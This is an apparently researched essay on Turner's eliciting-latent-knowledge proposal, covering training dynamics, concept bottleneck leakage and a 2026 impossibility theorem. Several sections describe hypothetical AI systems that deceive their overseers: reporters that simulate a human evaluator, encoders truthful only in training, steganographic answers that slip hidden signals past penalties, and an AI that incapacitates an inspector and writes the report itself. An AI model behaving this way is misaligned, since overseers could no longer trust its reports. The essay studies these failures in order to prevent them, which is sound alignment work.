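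Signs matter in bigger networks too. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs et al., 2025) studied the image classifier ResNet50 with 90% of its weights removed. With one method of choosing which weights to keep, the network reached 74.7% accuracy. It reached 74.9% when training was restarted with the final signs and random sizes, but only 70.9% with the final sizes and random signs. Yet about half of the signs had changed during the original training, many of them in the first ten epochs, when the network still had its other weights. A wrong starting sign therefore constrains training less in a large network than in a model with two numbers.

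### A way round the hill

In the inverted model, *e* has to pass through zero to get from −0.94 to the good side, and at zero the encoder conveys nothing. Suppose instead that the encoder and the reporter each have two numbers, drawn as an arrow on a page. The answer depends on how well the arrows line up, and *w* rewards the encoder's arrow for pointing in the faithful direction. Both arrows can then turn together, which keeps the answers equally good while the encoder gets steadily closer to faithful. The loss falls from 0.29 to 0.20 after a quarter turn and to 0.10 after a half turn, without ever rising, so the extra dimension turns the local minimum into a saddle point.

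This is one reason to expect fewer traps in large networks. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured the effect in small networks with one hidden layer. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" with 17 hidden units, running the training equations from 10,000 random starts for each size of student. The share of runs that found the best solution was 13% when the student had 17 hidden units, 59% when it had 18, and 99.6% when it had 19.

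In the failed runs, some of the student's units pointed in the opposite direction to the teacher's. The other units had adjusted to offset the error, much as the inverting reporter does for the inverted encoder, so training no longer pushed the reversed units to turn round. Giving the student one more unit than the teacher eliminated the traps with a single reversed unit, but some traps with two or more remained. The researchers also tested stability directly by adding a little noise to a stuck student's weights and resuming training. A student the same size as the teacher returned to where it had been, while one with an extra unit moved away.

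A larger network doesn't always avoid bad local minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with three hidden units for which a bad local minimum exists however wide the student is. Adding a learned linear connection directly from input to output removed such minima for a certain class of teachers and students.

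Regularisation makes bad minima even harder to avoid. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, studied how wide a network with one hidden layer must be before bad minima become rare. Without regularisation, a width of about the number of examples divided by the number of inputs is enough. With a penalty on squared weights, the width may have to grow as the number of examples raised to the power of the number of inputs. For 100 examples with three inputs each, these widths are about 33 units and a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even at the larger width, training from very small weights could still end in a bad minimum. Boursier and colleagues also point out that weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights under plain gradient descent but not under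 Adam, a popular training method for large models, so the exact thresholds don't transfer to networks trained with Adam and weight decay.

For large language models, the evidence comes from repeated training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty runs across five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the composition of their training batches. Accuracy was consistent within each size except in two runs, both of which had spikes in the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times, and the final loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.008.

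If runs often got stuck in minima of very different quality, their losses should vary more than this. But the runs could all be stopping at a similar distance from the best solution, and comparing them with each other wouldn't show it. More importantly for Turner's scheme, a language model's layers can learn any internal code that works, whereas Turner's encoder has to write into a frozen model of a human. That model might not have the spare dimensions that let the two arrows turn. It may also have no gradual path from believing that the diamond is there to believing that it is gone that keeps the answers right along the way. The general evidence about large networks therefore suggests that a local minimum is unlikely, but it is more likely in this design than in a network whose parts can all adapt.

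### When the reporter simulates a human

Turner's worry was about a reporter that gives up on the beliefs and simulates a human. Suppose its answer is a blend in which the beliefs have weight *α* and a perfect simulation has weight 1 − *α*. Simulating carries an extra penalty of 0.09, as in the earlier scores. If the penalty falls in proportion as the reporter simulates less, the loss is, apart from a constant,

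*L* = *α*²(1 − *e*)² + 0.09(1 − *α*).

When training starts with a fully inverted encoder (*e* = −1) and a reporter that only simulates (*α* = 0), relying very slightly on the beliefs adds almost no error, because the error grows with the square of *α*, but it reduces the penalty immediately. The reporter therefore moves to *α* ≈ 0.011. Its answers now depend a little on the beliefs, so training on the human labels begins to correct the encoder. As the encoder improves, the reporter relies on it more. The pair eventually escapes, but with a step size of 0.01 this takes about 100,000 steps, compared with a few hundred for the saddle point in the first model.

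The result is different if the penalty falls only when the reporter drops the simulation altogether. A reporter that simulates 99% of the time might need nearly all the machinery of one that always simulates. The penalty then stays at 0.09 for small values of *α*, and relying on false beliefs only adds errors. The reporter returns to *α* = 0, where the labels have no effect on the encoder, and no small change to the pair lowers the loss. So whether Turner's loop is a trap or just very slow depends partly on how the penalty measures complexity, which the proposal doesn't specify. In either case, training on the prediction task could still change the encoder.

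### Equal loss, different answers

An encoder that simulates a human who has watched the footage needs no trap to survive. Let *s* be the true state of the diamond and *v* what the camera shows, each +1 or −1. The encoder writes *as* + *bv*, so *a* measures how much it conveys the truth and *b* how much it conveys the footage. In every training episode *s* and *v* agree, and the loss is

*L* = (1 − *r*(*a* + *b*))².

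*a* and *b* affect the loss only through their sum, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If *r* starts out positive, with *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.3, *b* stays 0.2 larger than *a* throughout training. When a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the camera, *s* is −1 and *v* is +1, so the encoder outputs *b* − *a* = 0.2 and the reporter answers that the diamond is there.

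A penalty can break the tie, but it may favor the wrong solution. If it falls equally on *a* and *b*, the difference between them shrinks to zero and the encoder writes nothing when the camera is fooled. If conveying the truth is penalized twice as heavily as conveying the footage, *b* ends up twice as large as *a*, wherever training started. Christiano and colleagues expected this situation with a very large predictor, whose concepts are hard to translate.

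In real networks, runs with nearly equal loss can also behave differently. Among the fifty language models in *PolyPythias*, those of the same size had similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The models saw each city only as a code, without its coordinates. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples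 mixed the two groups.

On the mixed test, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the models did no better than expected without real generalisation. Accuracy on new examples of the trained kind was a poor predictor of these failures. Its median was 89%, and models that failed the mixed test did as well on these examples as models that passed. Choosing the 27 runs with the lowest original loss didn't help either, since only two of them were among the 15 that generalised well.

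The difference lay in how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the internal states of a good one, their accuracy on the mixed test rose from about 7% to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left it at 7%. These models had no human-readable encoder, and the differences appeared only after further training, so the comparison with Turner's scheme is loose. But the experiment shows that neither a low loss nor correct answers on familiar cases guarantees a representation that works elsewhere.

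Theory only partly predicts which of several equally good solutions training will find. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), gradient descent modestly favours minima that occupy a large volume of parameter space. Some minima with smaller volumes generalise better, but training rarely finds them unless a larger dataset changes the landscape. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that the training method also influences which solution training finds. It suggests that larger models have many more minima, so training is more likely to end in one close to where it started. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), includes the question of which algorithm training selects when many fit the data.

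More informative data could break a tie, but it may have to be included from the start of training. Yang and Park trained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. When they added the missing relations later, none of 25 runs generalised to mixed cases. Copying the internal states of a model that had seen mixed data from the start helped. Using that remedy in Turner's scheme would require a model already known to have a faithful encoder.

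## Does the prediction task reward a faithful encoder in the first place?

If an unfaithful encoder has the lowest loss, even training that never gets stuck will end with one. In the toy model of the inverted encoder, this would mean the prediction pressure *w* is zero or negative. The human answers can't correct this, because they cover only what people can check. Turner's scheme therefore depends on whether honest translation is the best way to get useful work out of the human imitator.

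### The case for honest translation

The most obvious bad encoder is the human simulator, which gets every training question right. Turner replies in *ELK Proposal* that this encoder wastes the proportion *p* of the thinking time. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar argument about its own version of the scheme, that a predictor that simulates the human has already done all the work the human model could have done for it.

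With *n* = 30 and *p* = 1/3, as before, the system with a human-simulating encoder has only the predictor's 20 steps of useful thinking. If a step of honest human thinking is worth a fifth of a predictor step, a faithful encoder adds the equivalent of two predictor steps. The forecast improves slightly, and the answers stay equally good.

This advantage disappears if the predictor can forecast the training videos perfectly in 20 steps. To fix this, Turner proposes setting *p* close to 1 in some episodes, so that the imitator has to do most of the work. The advantage also shrinks if a very capable predictor gains little from human thinking. Turner asks whether the scheme would definitely fail with a simulated person whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average. If so, Turner would take it as a bad sign, since the scheme is unlikely to start working robustly somewhere between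 low and high human intelligence.

A predictor could also erase its internal state at the last moment and keep only the forecast, leaving the encoder nothing else to translate. Turner replies that erasing takes time that could have gone into the forecast. But erasing might take only one step in thirty, and a penalty on the encoder's complexity could outweigh the loss of that step, because the encoder can be simpler if it doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts from the final state.

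### Random hand-offs and extra thinking time

Turner's random schedule guards against an encoder that translates honestly midway and simulates a human at the end. One commenter on the post raised the related problem that the predictor might reason in human concepts until the hand-off and then, "once the threat of translation is past", switch to its own concepts, which would leave the encoder useless at the end. The commenter suggested handing over to the imitator a random number of times at random intervals.

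Turner answered that the random schedule was a similar change, but the two aren't quite equivalent. If each episode has only one hand-off, the predictor's state afterwards contains the decoder's output, which indicates that no further hand-off is coming. With a random number of hand-offs, another could always follow. Episodes with *p* = 0 help somewhat, because the encoder has to answer questions from a state that contains no decoder output.

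Randomness alone doesn't stop an encoder from preparing beliefs that serve both the reporter and the decoder. Such an encoder simulates a human and sets the imitator's initial beliefs so that the reporter gives the right answer if it reads them immediately. If the imitator keeps thinking instead, the beliefs turn into something that helps the decoder but has no meaningful connection with the vault. For example, the simulated person might start out believing that the diamond is safe, but also hold some odd beliefs about the lighting that become an intermediate result for the forecast after ten steps of reasoning.

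This is why Turner lets the imitator think for a varying time before the reporter reads it. The imitator's beliefs must now support the right answer after two steps as well as after twenty. Turner expects the change to rule out "fragile" encodings, which stop making sense when a person reflects on them, and perhaps to push training towards more faithful ones. However, the loss penalises only wrong answers, so the odd beliefs about the lighting can survive as long as they never affect an answer that people grade.

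### Encoders that are truthful only in training

The researcher known as janus suggested an encoder that checks whether humans could understand the situation without its help, and translates accurately only if they could. People understand all the training episodes, so this encoder has the same training loss as a faithful one.

Turner thinks training is unlikely to produce the janus encoder but allows that it may count as a counterexample in "the ELK game". In this method, from Christiano and colleagues, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. The strategy has to work in every case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however improbable. But Christiano and colleagues set aside some contrived failures that they expect realistic regularisation to prevent, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when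 it says "banana". The janus encoder is similar, since its check adds complexity and does nothing useful during training.

A less contrived encoder could behave in much the same way. Turner notes that the predictor might divide up the work and give the imitator only the parts of the situation that humans are comparatively good at thinking about. The encoder would then learn to translate people, doors and trapdoors, but might never learn to translate interference with the camera's electronics. It needs no check for whether a human would understand, because it never learned to translate the other parts. A complexity penalty that eliminates the janus encoder would favour this one.

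More varied training videos might help. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* relies on training situations in which a good forecast requires superhuman understanding. Turner's training set contains no such situations, because every example comes with a human answer. But the prediction loss needs only the video, so developers could add episodes that nobody can follow, without questions. An encoder that stopped translating in those episodes would lose the imitator's help with them. This would favour a faithful encoder only if the imitator can still help when the full situation is beyond human understanding and honest translation is the best way to get that help.

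Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample to the second assumption. In it, the encoder works out what imaginary extra cameras would show and gives the simulated person those video feeds, instead of translating the predictor's knowledge into beliefs. The feeds match what real cameras in the same places would show. In training, they give the simulated person a correct picture of the situation, so the imitator's thinking should help the forecast about as much as it would with a faithful encoder.

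This encoder does better than a human simulator in the example of the thief with the screen. An imaginary camera on the ceiling shows an empty pedestal, and the simulated person concludes that the diamond is gone. But if the thief leaves a glass copy that looks like the diamond from every angle, all the imaginary cameras show a diamond, so the reporter answers that the diamond is still there, even though the predictor represents the object as glass.

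Adding other imaginary instruments would only recreate the problem with those instruments. Christiano and colleagues considered installing more real sensors, but worried that a sophisticated enough plan could fool every sensor. They also count a person who inspects the vault and writes a report as a sensor, because the AI system might incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

Turner accepts Hubinger's case as a definite counterexample unless something rules it out. The two encoders do equally well on the answers and about equally well on the forecast, so small differences could decide between them. The simulated person needs some time to interpret the feeds, which favours direct translation. But the predictor already has to produce video, and adding a few more angles may be simpler than learning a dictionary of human beliefs.

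### The imitator as spare hardware

Another commenter asked Turner why explaining things to the imitator would be the best way to use it. The encoder could show the simulated person several video clips and ask which looks most realistic, without revealing anything about the diamond. Or gradient descent might treat the imitator as a "reservoir". In reservoir computing, engineers feed signals into a fixed network and train only a readout that uses the network's reactions, whatever they are.

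Turner replied that this is what happens with the current architecture. The post had argued that the intended network would solve the problem, but had not claimed that only this network has minimal loss. Turner's original intuition was that the human net is "set up to be useful at predicting given honest information", and that pressure for simpler reporters would force some honesty. Turner later moved away from this view and started looking for a clear counterexample.

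The Alignment Research Center gave a particularly clear example of how prediction could reward an unfaithful encoder. Suppose the predictor needs the result of some computation *C*. The translated state describes a world with a computer in the corner that is running *C*, and whose output affects what happens next. To predict events in this invented world, the human model computes the output, and the predictor uses the result in its own forecast. If the predictor could choose any *C*, and the human model spent nearly all its effort computing it, this would be an essentially optimal way to use the human model. But the human model's beliefs would have almost no connection with reality.

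The numbers below extend the earlier example under the assumption that a step of human thinking is worth 0.2 predictor steps when the encoder is honest or uses imaginary cameras, and 0.5 when it describes a fictional computer.

| What the encoder gives the imitator | Useful thinking at *p* = 1/3 | Useful thinking at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The beliefs of a simulated viewer | 20 | 3 |
| Honest beliefs | 22 | 8.4 |
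| Imaginary camera feeds | 22 | 8.4 |
| A fictional computer running *C* | 25 | 16.5 |

Raising *p* makes human simulation much worse than honest translation, as Turner intended, but it also increases the fictional computer's advantage over honest translation from 3 steps to 8.1. The prediction loss favours whichever use of the imitator does the most computation, and does so more strongly when *p* is larger.

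In Turner's scheme, the encoder also has to support correct answers in training. It could do so by placing the fictional computer somewhere nobody asks about, such as the building next door, and giving the simulated person a viewer's beliefs about the diamond. The prediction task would then not reward the encoder for translating the diamond's location honestly, and the viewer's beliefs would be enough to match the human answers.

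How much a fictional computer could achieve depends on the human model's abilities. The Alignment Research Center's version may reason at a superhuman level, while Turner's imitator copies an ordinary person, who would do most computations poorly. An ordinary person is better at judging what people will do than at computing, and honest information about the thief may be the best input for that judgment. The fictional computer is therefore a stronger objection to the Alignment Research Center's version than to Turner's. The commenter's question about realistic clips is a problem for both, because ordinary people can answer it.

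Leo Gao pointed out that the encoder's own computing power matters too. Translation probably takes more computation as the predictor grows, and simulation doesn't, so the encoder might do better to simulate a human, put the right answers into the imitator, and spend the rest of its computation on the forecast. It would store that work in other parts of the imitator, where the decoder could use it.

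Suppose the encoder has 12 steps of its own, simulating a human takes 4, and honest translation makes the imitator's thinking worth 2 extra steps. Simulation leaves 8 steps for the forecast. If honest translation takes 3 steps, it leaves the equivalent of 9 + 2 = 11, which is better than simulation. If it takes 10, it leaves only 2 + 2 = 4. Honest translation is better as long as it takes fewer than 6 steps, so the incentive could be right for a weak predictor and wrong for a strong one.

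Turner lists this as an unresolved issue and gives no reply. The extra thinking time may offer some protection, since the imitator's reasoning could overwrite the stored work. But in a Bayes net, beliefs that are unconnected to the evidence don't change during inference, and the encoder could store its work in those.

Training might reward even a mostly faithful encoder for distorting some information, because people make mistakes. If the simulated person always underestimates how fast thieves move, the decoder can correct the conclusion afterwards and the encoder can stay faithful. But if the mistakes are less regular, the best forecast might come from giving the person false information that leads to a more useful conclusion. Turner considers replacing the person's reasoning with perfect inference, which would remove the mistakes. But the approach would then be less likely to carry over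 to real human thinking, which may not fit neatly into a Bayes net.

Turner was still excited about the proposal because it seemed to defeat the simple human simulator in an interesting way, but gave a 90% probability that every simple design has a counterexample. This estimate concerns the worst case, not how often training would actually find one of these encoders. A design with a known counterexample might still work with many real predictors.

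### Rewarding reports for being useful to another AI

The bottleneck designs are among the proposals that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. The Alignment Research Center came to these proposals from a simpler idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the footage and the actions.

But a reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, then answering as if that world were real. The answers vary widely and carry no honest information about the diamond. Requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI should prevent this, especially if the second AI has limited computing power and can't reconstruct the predictor's state from arbitrary choices. In the most common form of the proposal, the second AI had to guess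 the predictor's activations. In others, it forecast later observations or performed a physical task, such as tampering with sensors or defending them.

A reporter can get around the requirement through steganography. Even if its wording is controlled, it can hide information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Suppose there are twenty such yes-or-no questions, and the more likely answer to each is true 95% of the time. Honest answers then carry about 0.29 bits each, or 5.7 bits in total. A reporter that uses each answer as an arbitrary signal can transmit 20 bits, and the second AI can easily learn what the signals mean. Entries that failed in this way received only an honourable mention.

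Contestants proposed two main kinds of fix. One limited the room for hidden signals by removing everything from an answer except its meaning, or by asking only questions with few possible answers. The other required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The Alignment Research Center thought such measures could make steganography much harder to compute.

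Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalising answers that are long or have high entropy, meaning that they are hard to predict. They would also penalise questions and answers that don't look human, using a model trained to distinguish real examples from generated ones, as in a generative adversarial network. The penalties are also meant to stop the second network from just asking what was in the video. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar acknowledge that limiting the length of answers could make the system less competitive, though perhaps not by much if a short summary in human terms is enough for a good forecast.

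In the twenty-question example, an entropy penalty works because the arbitrary signals are less predictable than the truth. The Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample removes this difference. The reporter describes one complete, consistent world that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, and its choice of world encodes the message. If the person's uncertainty is well calibrated, the chosen worlds have the same statistics as true ones, so no penalty based only on the footage and the answers could distinguish them.

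A simple place to hide such a message is in answers about the far side of the moon, where the reporter can invent details without contradicting anything else. Developers can avoid irrelevant questions like these, but they have to ask about tampering, which the footage also leaves open, because that is why they are building the reporter. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently and considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that failed only in this case. When asked about steganography, the prize-winning trio said that simple measures like an entropy penalty don't address the general problem. Hoagy Cunningham, in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, agrees that hidden information is the biggest flaw in the proposal to have an AI write notes to itself.

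Steganography is less of a threat in Turner's scheme, because the predictor keeps its own state and doesn't need to pass itself hidden information. But the predictor lacks computing time, so the corresponding problem is an encoder that uses the imitator's computation for a disguised purpose. Gao's encoder is an exception, because it computes new results that the predictor's state doesn't contain and has to pass them through the imitator to the decoder undetected. It needs a private code to do this, like those Dingeto found in a small synthetic system.

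### What the 2026 impossibility theorem covers

All these encoders pass the training questions but fail on something nobody could have labelled. In 2026, Friedl, Ward and co-authors proved a theorem about this pattern that applies to many training methods. They model training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net that also has nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. The agent's decision is its answer to a question. An honest answer is the value the agent considers most probable, whether or not it is true.

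The theorem assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question asks for the value of one variable, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. An evaluator, such as a human, rewards answers that match its own best guess. The evaluator is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one other. As far as the developers know, the training method could produce any of the agents that do equally well in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which answers with whatever the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent.

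The proof compares a rule that rewards the answer most likely to be true with a rule that rewards the answer the evaluator believes. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so both rules favour the same behaviour there. An agent that is optimal for the second rule in every situation is therefore also optimal for the first rule in training, so an indifferent method may produce it.

A companion theorem proves the stronger conclusion that every agent performing optimally in training is an evaluation simulator, provided the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Purely random mistakes needn't have this effect, because an agent that can't predict them still does best by giving the answer it considers most probable. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer affects nothing but the reward.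 It builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their environment works.

The main theorem shows that training is not guaranteed to go right, but it does not give the probability that it will go wrong. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which real training methods may not satisfy, since gradient descent and regularisation make some solutions more likely than others. Because everyone uses the same variables, the theorem does not cover the translation between ontologies that Turner's encoder has to learn. The problem it identifies would remain even if translation were easy.

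Turner's scheme is meant to avoid this indifference. The question-answering loss alone can't distinguish an honest system from an evaluation simulator, but the prediction loss might. If a human-simulating encoder makes the forecast worse, the two systems no longer do equally well in training, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the forecasts are equally good, as they roughly are with Hubinger's imaginary cameras, the same argument applies even with both losses.

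The theorem is stated for feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Turner's encoder reads the predictor's internal state, but the theorem still applies because both losses grade only outputs, the forecast and the answers. A loss that graded the internal computation could separate two systems that behave identically in training. Turner's complexity penalty is a simple example, although it might favour the wrong system. Feedback from interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, would also fall outside the theorem, and the paper that proves it leaves such feedback to future work. Developers would still have to know that the tool was right when the camera had been fooled. If they had tested it only on episodes that people can check, they would face the same ambiguity about the tool.

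## Can the intended encoder be learned first?

Turner's loop can't start without a bad encoder. If training produced the intended encoder first, the reporter could read accurate beliefs from the beginning and would not need to simulate a human. Turner set aside whether this is possible. Developers have some influence over it because they choose the order in which the parts learn.

### What the encoder learns early on

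Whether the intended encoder can be learned first depends on the starting weights, as the model of the inverted encoder showed, and on how many learned parts lie between the encoder and each loss. A correction from the human answers passes through only the reporter before it reaches the encoder, while a correction from the forecast passes through both the decoder and whatever part of the predictor uses the decoder's output.

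In the earlier model of two parts that don't affect each other, both took about 200 steps to get from 0.01 to 0.5. With a third part in the row, they take about 4,900 steps. The difference is smaller if they start at 0.1, when they take about 90 steps without the third part and 410 with it. The human answers may therefore shape the encoder well before the prediction task does, and they can't be used to distinguish a faithful encoder from one that simulates a human. Developers could compensate by giving the answers a small weight *λ* at first.

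It also matters how much the predictor knows when the encoder starts learning. One reader of *ELK Proposal* asked when the encoder and decoder train. If they train alongside the predictor, as Turner intends, the predictor's state at first holds little beyond the footage. There is no hidden knowledge to translate yet, so the encoder can support correct answers only by working them out from what the camera shows. If developers instead attach the encoder to a finished predictor, the hidden knowledge is there from the first step. But the encoder then has to learn the full-sized dictionary from the start, and simulating a human may be simpler.

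### Three possible orders

Developers could first train the encoder on the prediction task alone, together with the predictor and the decoder, and add a reporter later. No reporter can corrupt the encoder during the first stage, but nothing makes the simulated person's beliefs match the true answers. Suppose the encoder swaps left and right, so that the simulated person believes the thief is heading for the left-hand door instead of the right-hand one. The person reasons about the thief just as well, and the decoder swaps the conclusion back. A reporter that later learns from human answers can learn to swap it back too, so this error is fairly harmless. The first stage could also produce an encoder that describes a fictional computer, which is a more serious error. If developers then freeze the encoder, the human answers can't repair it, and the reporter's best option may be to simulate a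 human.

Developers could instead train the reporter first, because the human imitator works before any training begins. Turner doesn't propose this, but the scheme allows it. Developers would show the simulated person ordinary footage, let it form beliefs, and train the reporter to turn those beliefs into the labeller's answers. At this stage, the reporter would have to learn only the query function. They would then freeze the reporter and train everything else.

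Freezing the reporter stops it from adapting to the encoder, so it can't switch to simulating a human or learn to reverse a false belief. In the model of the inverted encoder, fixing *r* at 1 makes the loss on the answers (1 − *e*)². This loss has its only minimum at *e* = 1, so training corrects the encoder wherever it starts.

But an encoder that simulates a human still passes. In the earlier model, the encoder writes *as* + *bv*, mixing the true state of the diamond with what the camera shows. If *r* is fixed at 1 and training starts with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, it ends with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6. The system then gets every training answer right, but it still answers that the diamond is there when the thief fools the camera. This order of training may even favour such an encoder, because the reporter has only been trained on the beliefs of somebody who watched the footage. A faithful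 encoder sometimes supplies facts that no viewer would have, and the reporter has not been trained on those. Developers could include some in the first stage by letting the simulated person learn about the vault in other ways, for example from an inspection.

| Order | Can a bad reporter keep the encoder bad? | What ties beliefs to the truth | Encoders that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder first, then frozen | No | Only their usefulness for the forecast | Any that gets useful work out of the imitator |
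| Reporter first, then frozen | No | Human answers, read in the ordinary way, and the forecast | Human simulators and imaginary cameras |
| Both at once | Yes | The same losses, but the reporter can adapt to false beliefs | The same, plus encoders whose errors the reporter reverses or ignores |

Changing the order of training doesn't escape the impossibility theorem described earlier. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines a training strategy broadly enough to include the choice of data, objective and training algorithm, so a new order also counts as a strategy. It helps only if it makes an honest system more likely than an evaluation simulator that does equally well in training.

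### The same choice in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have compared similar training orders in concept bottleneck models. In these models, an encoder predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour, and a second part, the head, works out the final answer from those concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained them in three ways on two tasks: grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, and identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

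| Training | What the head learns from | Can the task loss change the encoder? | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | No | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The finished encoder's output | No | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The encoder's output while both change | Yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The x-ray figures are typical distances from the correct grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. Joint training did best on birds, and its concepts looked just as accurate, with an error of 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the other two. But when Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the results improved most with independent training, where the head had learned from true concepts. The same change made the grades slightly worse in a joint x-ray model that gave the concepts little weight. Its head had adapted to distorted concepts, so correcting them did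 harm, as it would for a reporter that had come to use the door belief as a sign of tampering.

In these experiments, people supply the correct value of every concept, so "encoder first" means training the encoder on true labels. Turner's encoder has no such labels for beliefs about invisible tampering, which limits the analogy. The experiments can show how a reader comes to depend on distortions, but not whether an encoder would learn to report what people can't check.

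### Leakage, and what freezing the encoder does not stop

Researchers call the extra information in a concept's value leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by comparing a learned concept *ĉ* with the true concept *c*:

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Here *y* is the correct final answer, *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about it, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive if the learned concept is more informative about the answer than the true concept.

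In one example, the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. A joint model with very weak concept supervision learned values for the first concept that resembled the answer more than the concept. This problem may not show up in ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and answer accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When they inserted the true concepts, the first model's answer accuracy did not drop, while the second's fell by 30 percentage points.

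In jointly trained models, putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight often made training fail. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the head was too simple for the task. The result for simple heads suggests a risk for Turner's scheme, which uses a penalty to keep the reporter simple. If the query function is more complicated than the penalty allows, joint training could move some of the computation needed to answer questions into the simulated person's beliefs.

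Papers disagree on whether training the encoder first prevents leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents sequential training as a compromise that reduces leakage. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls its own sequential variant a "zero-leakage protocol", because the task loss can't affect the concepts. That variant still identified 72.1% of birds correctly from 16 concepts and 73.8% from all 112. Parisini and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.

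The two sides seem to mean different things by leakage. Freezing the encoder stops the task from distorting the concepts, but the head can still use any other information they contain. An encoder might give "black wings" a probability of 0.7 for crows and 0.9 for blackbirds, and the head can learn to use that difference to tell the species apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on a distinction between a "sufficient" representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, and a "minimal" one, which contains nothing else. Training an encoder to predict concepts accurately encourages only sufficiency. Rounding every concept to yes or no before passing it to the head removes most of the capacity for extra information, and models that combine this with independent training have no leakage by construction.

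*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. A model that uses only the labelled meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. One model that got its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, because its head could extract the answer from their continuous values, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. Developers could adapt this test to Turner's scheme by checking whether a reporter still learns to answer correctly from scrambled beliefs, which would show that it isn't reading them in the ordinary way.

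### A case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice. One bird classifier had 22 labelled concepts and 500 extra channels with no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally accurately.

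Training the leaky model with an additional loss, which penalises the head for a wrong answer when the true concepts are inserted, made it use the concepts much as the independent model did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, about as many as two independent models share. Without the additional loss, they shared an average of 2.0.

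According to Espinosa Zarlenga, once the head has to respond correctly when true concept values are put in certain positions, the simplest encoder stores the concepts there, since storing them elsewhere would take extra work. One experiment applied the additional loss to 22 neurons in an ordinary network, without training any neurons to match concepts. Those 22 still came to track the corresponding concepts, scoring 81 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

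This is the best evidence that a reader's habits can give an encoder's output its intended meaning, which the reporter-first order relies on. Turner's scheme could use the technique without freezing anything. In some training episodes, developers would overwrite the simulated person's beliefs with ones known to be correct and require the reporter to answer from them. Copying the 500 additional channels is less attractive. They are harmless for naming birds, but in the vault they might carry the facts about tampering that people most want to read.

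### Predictive Concept Decoders

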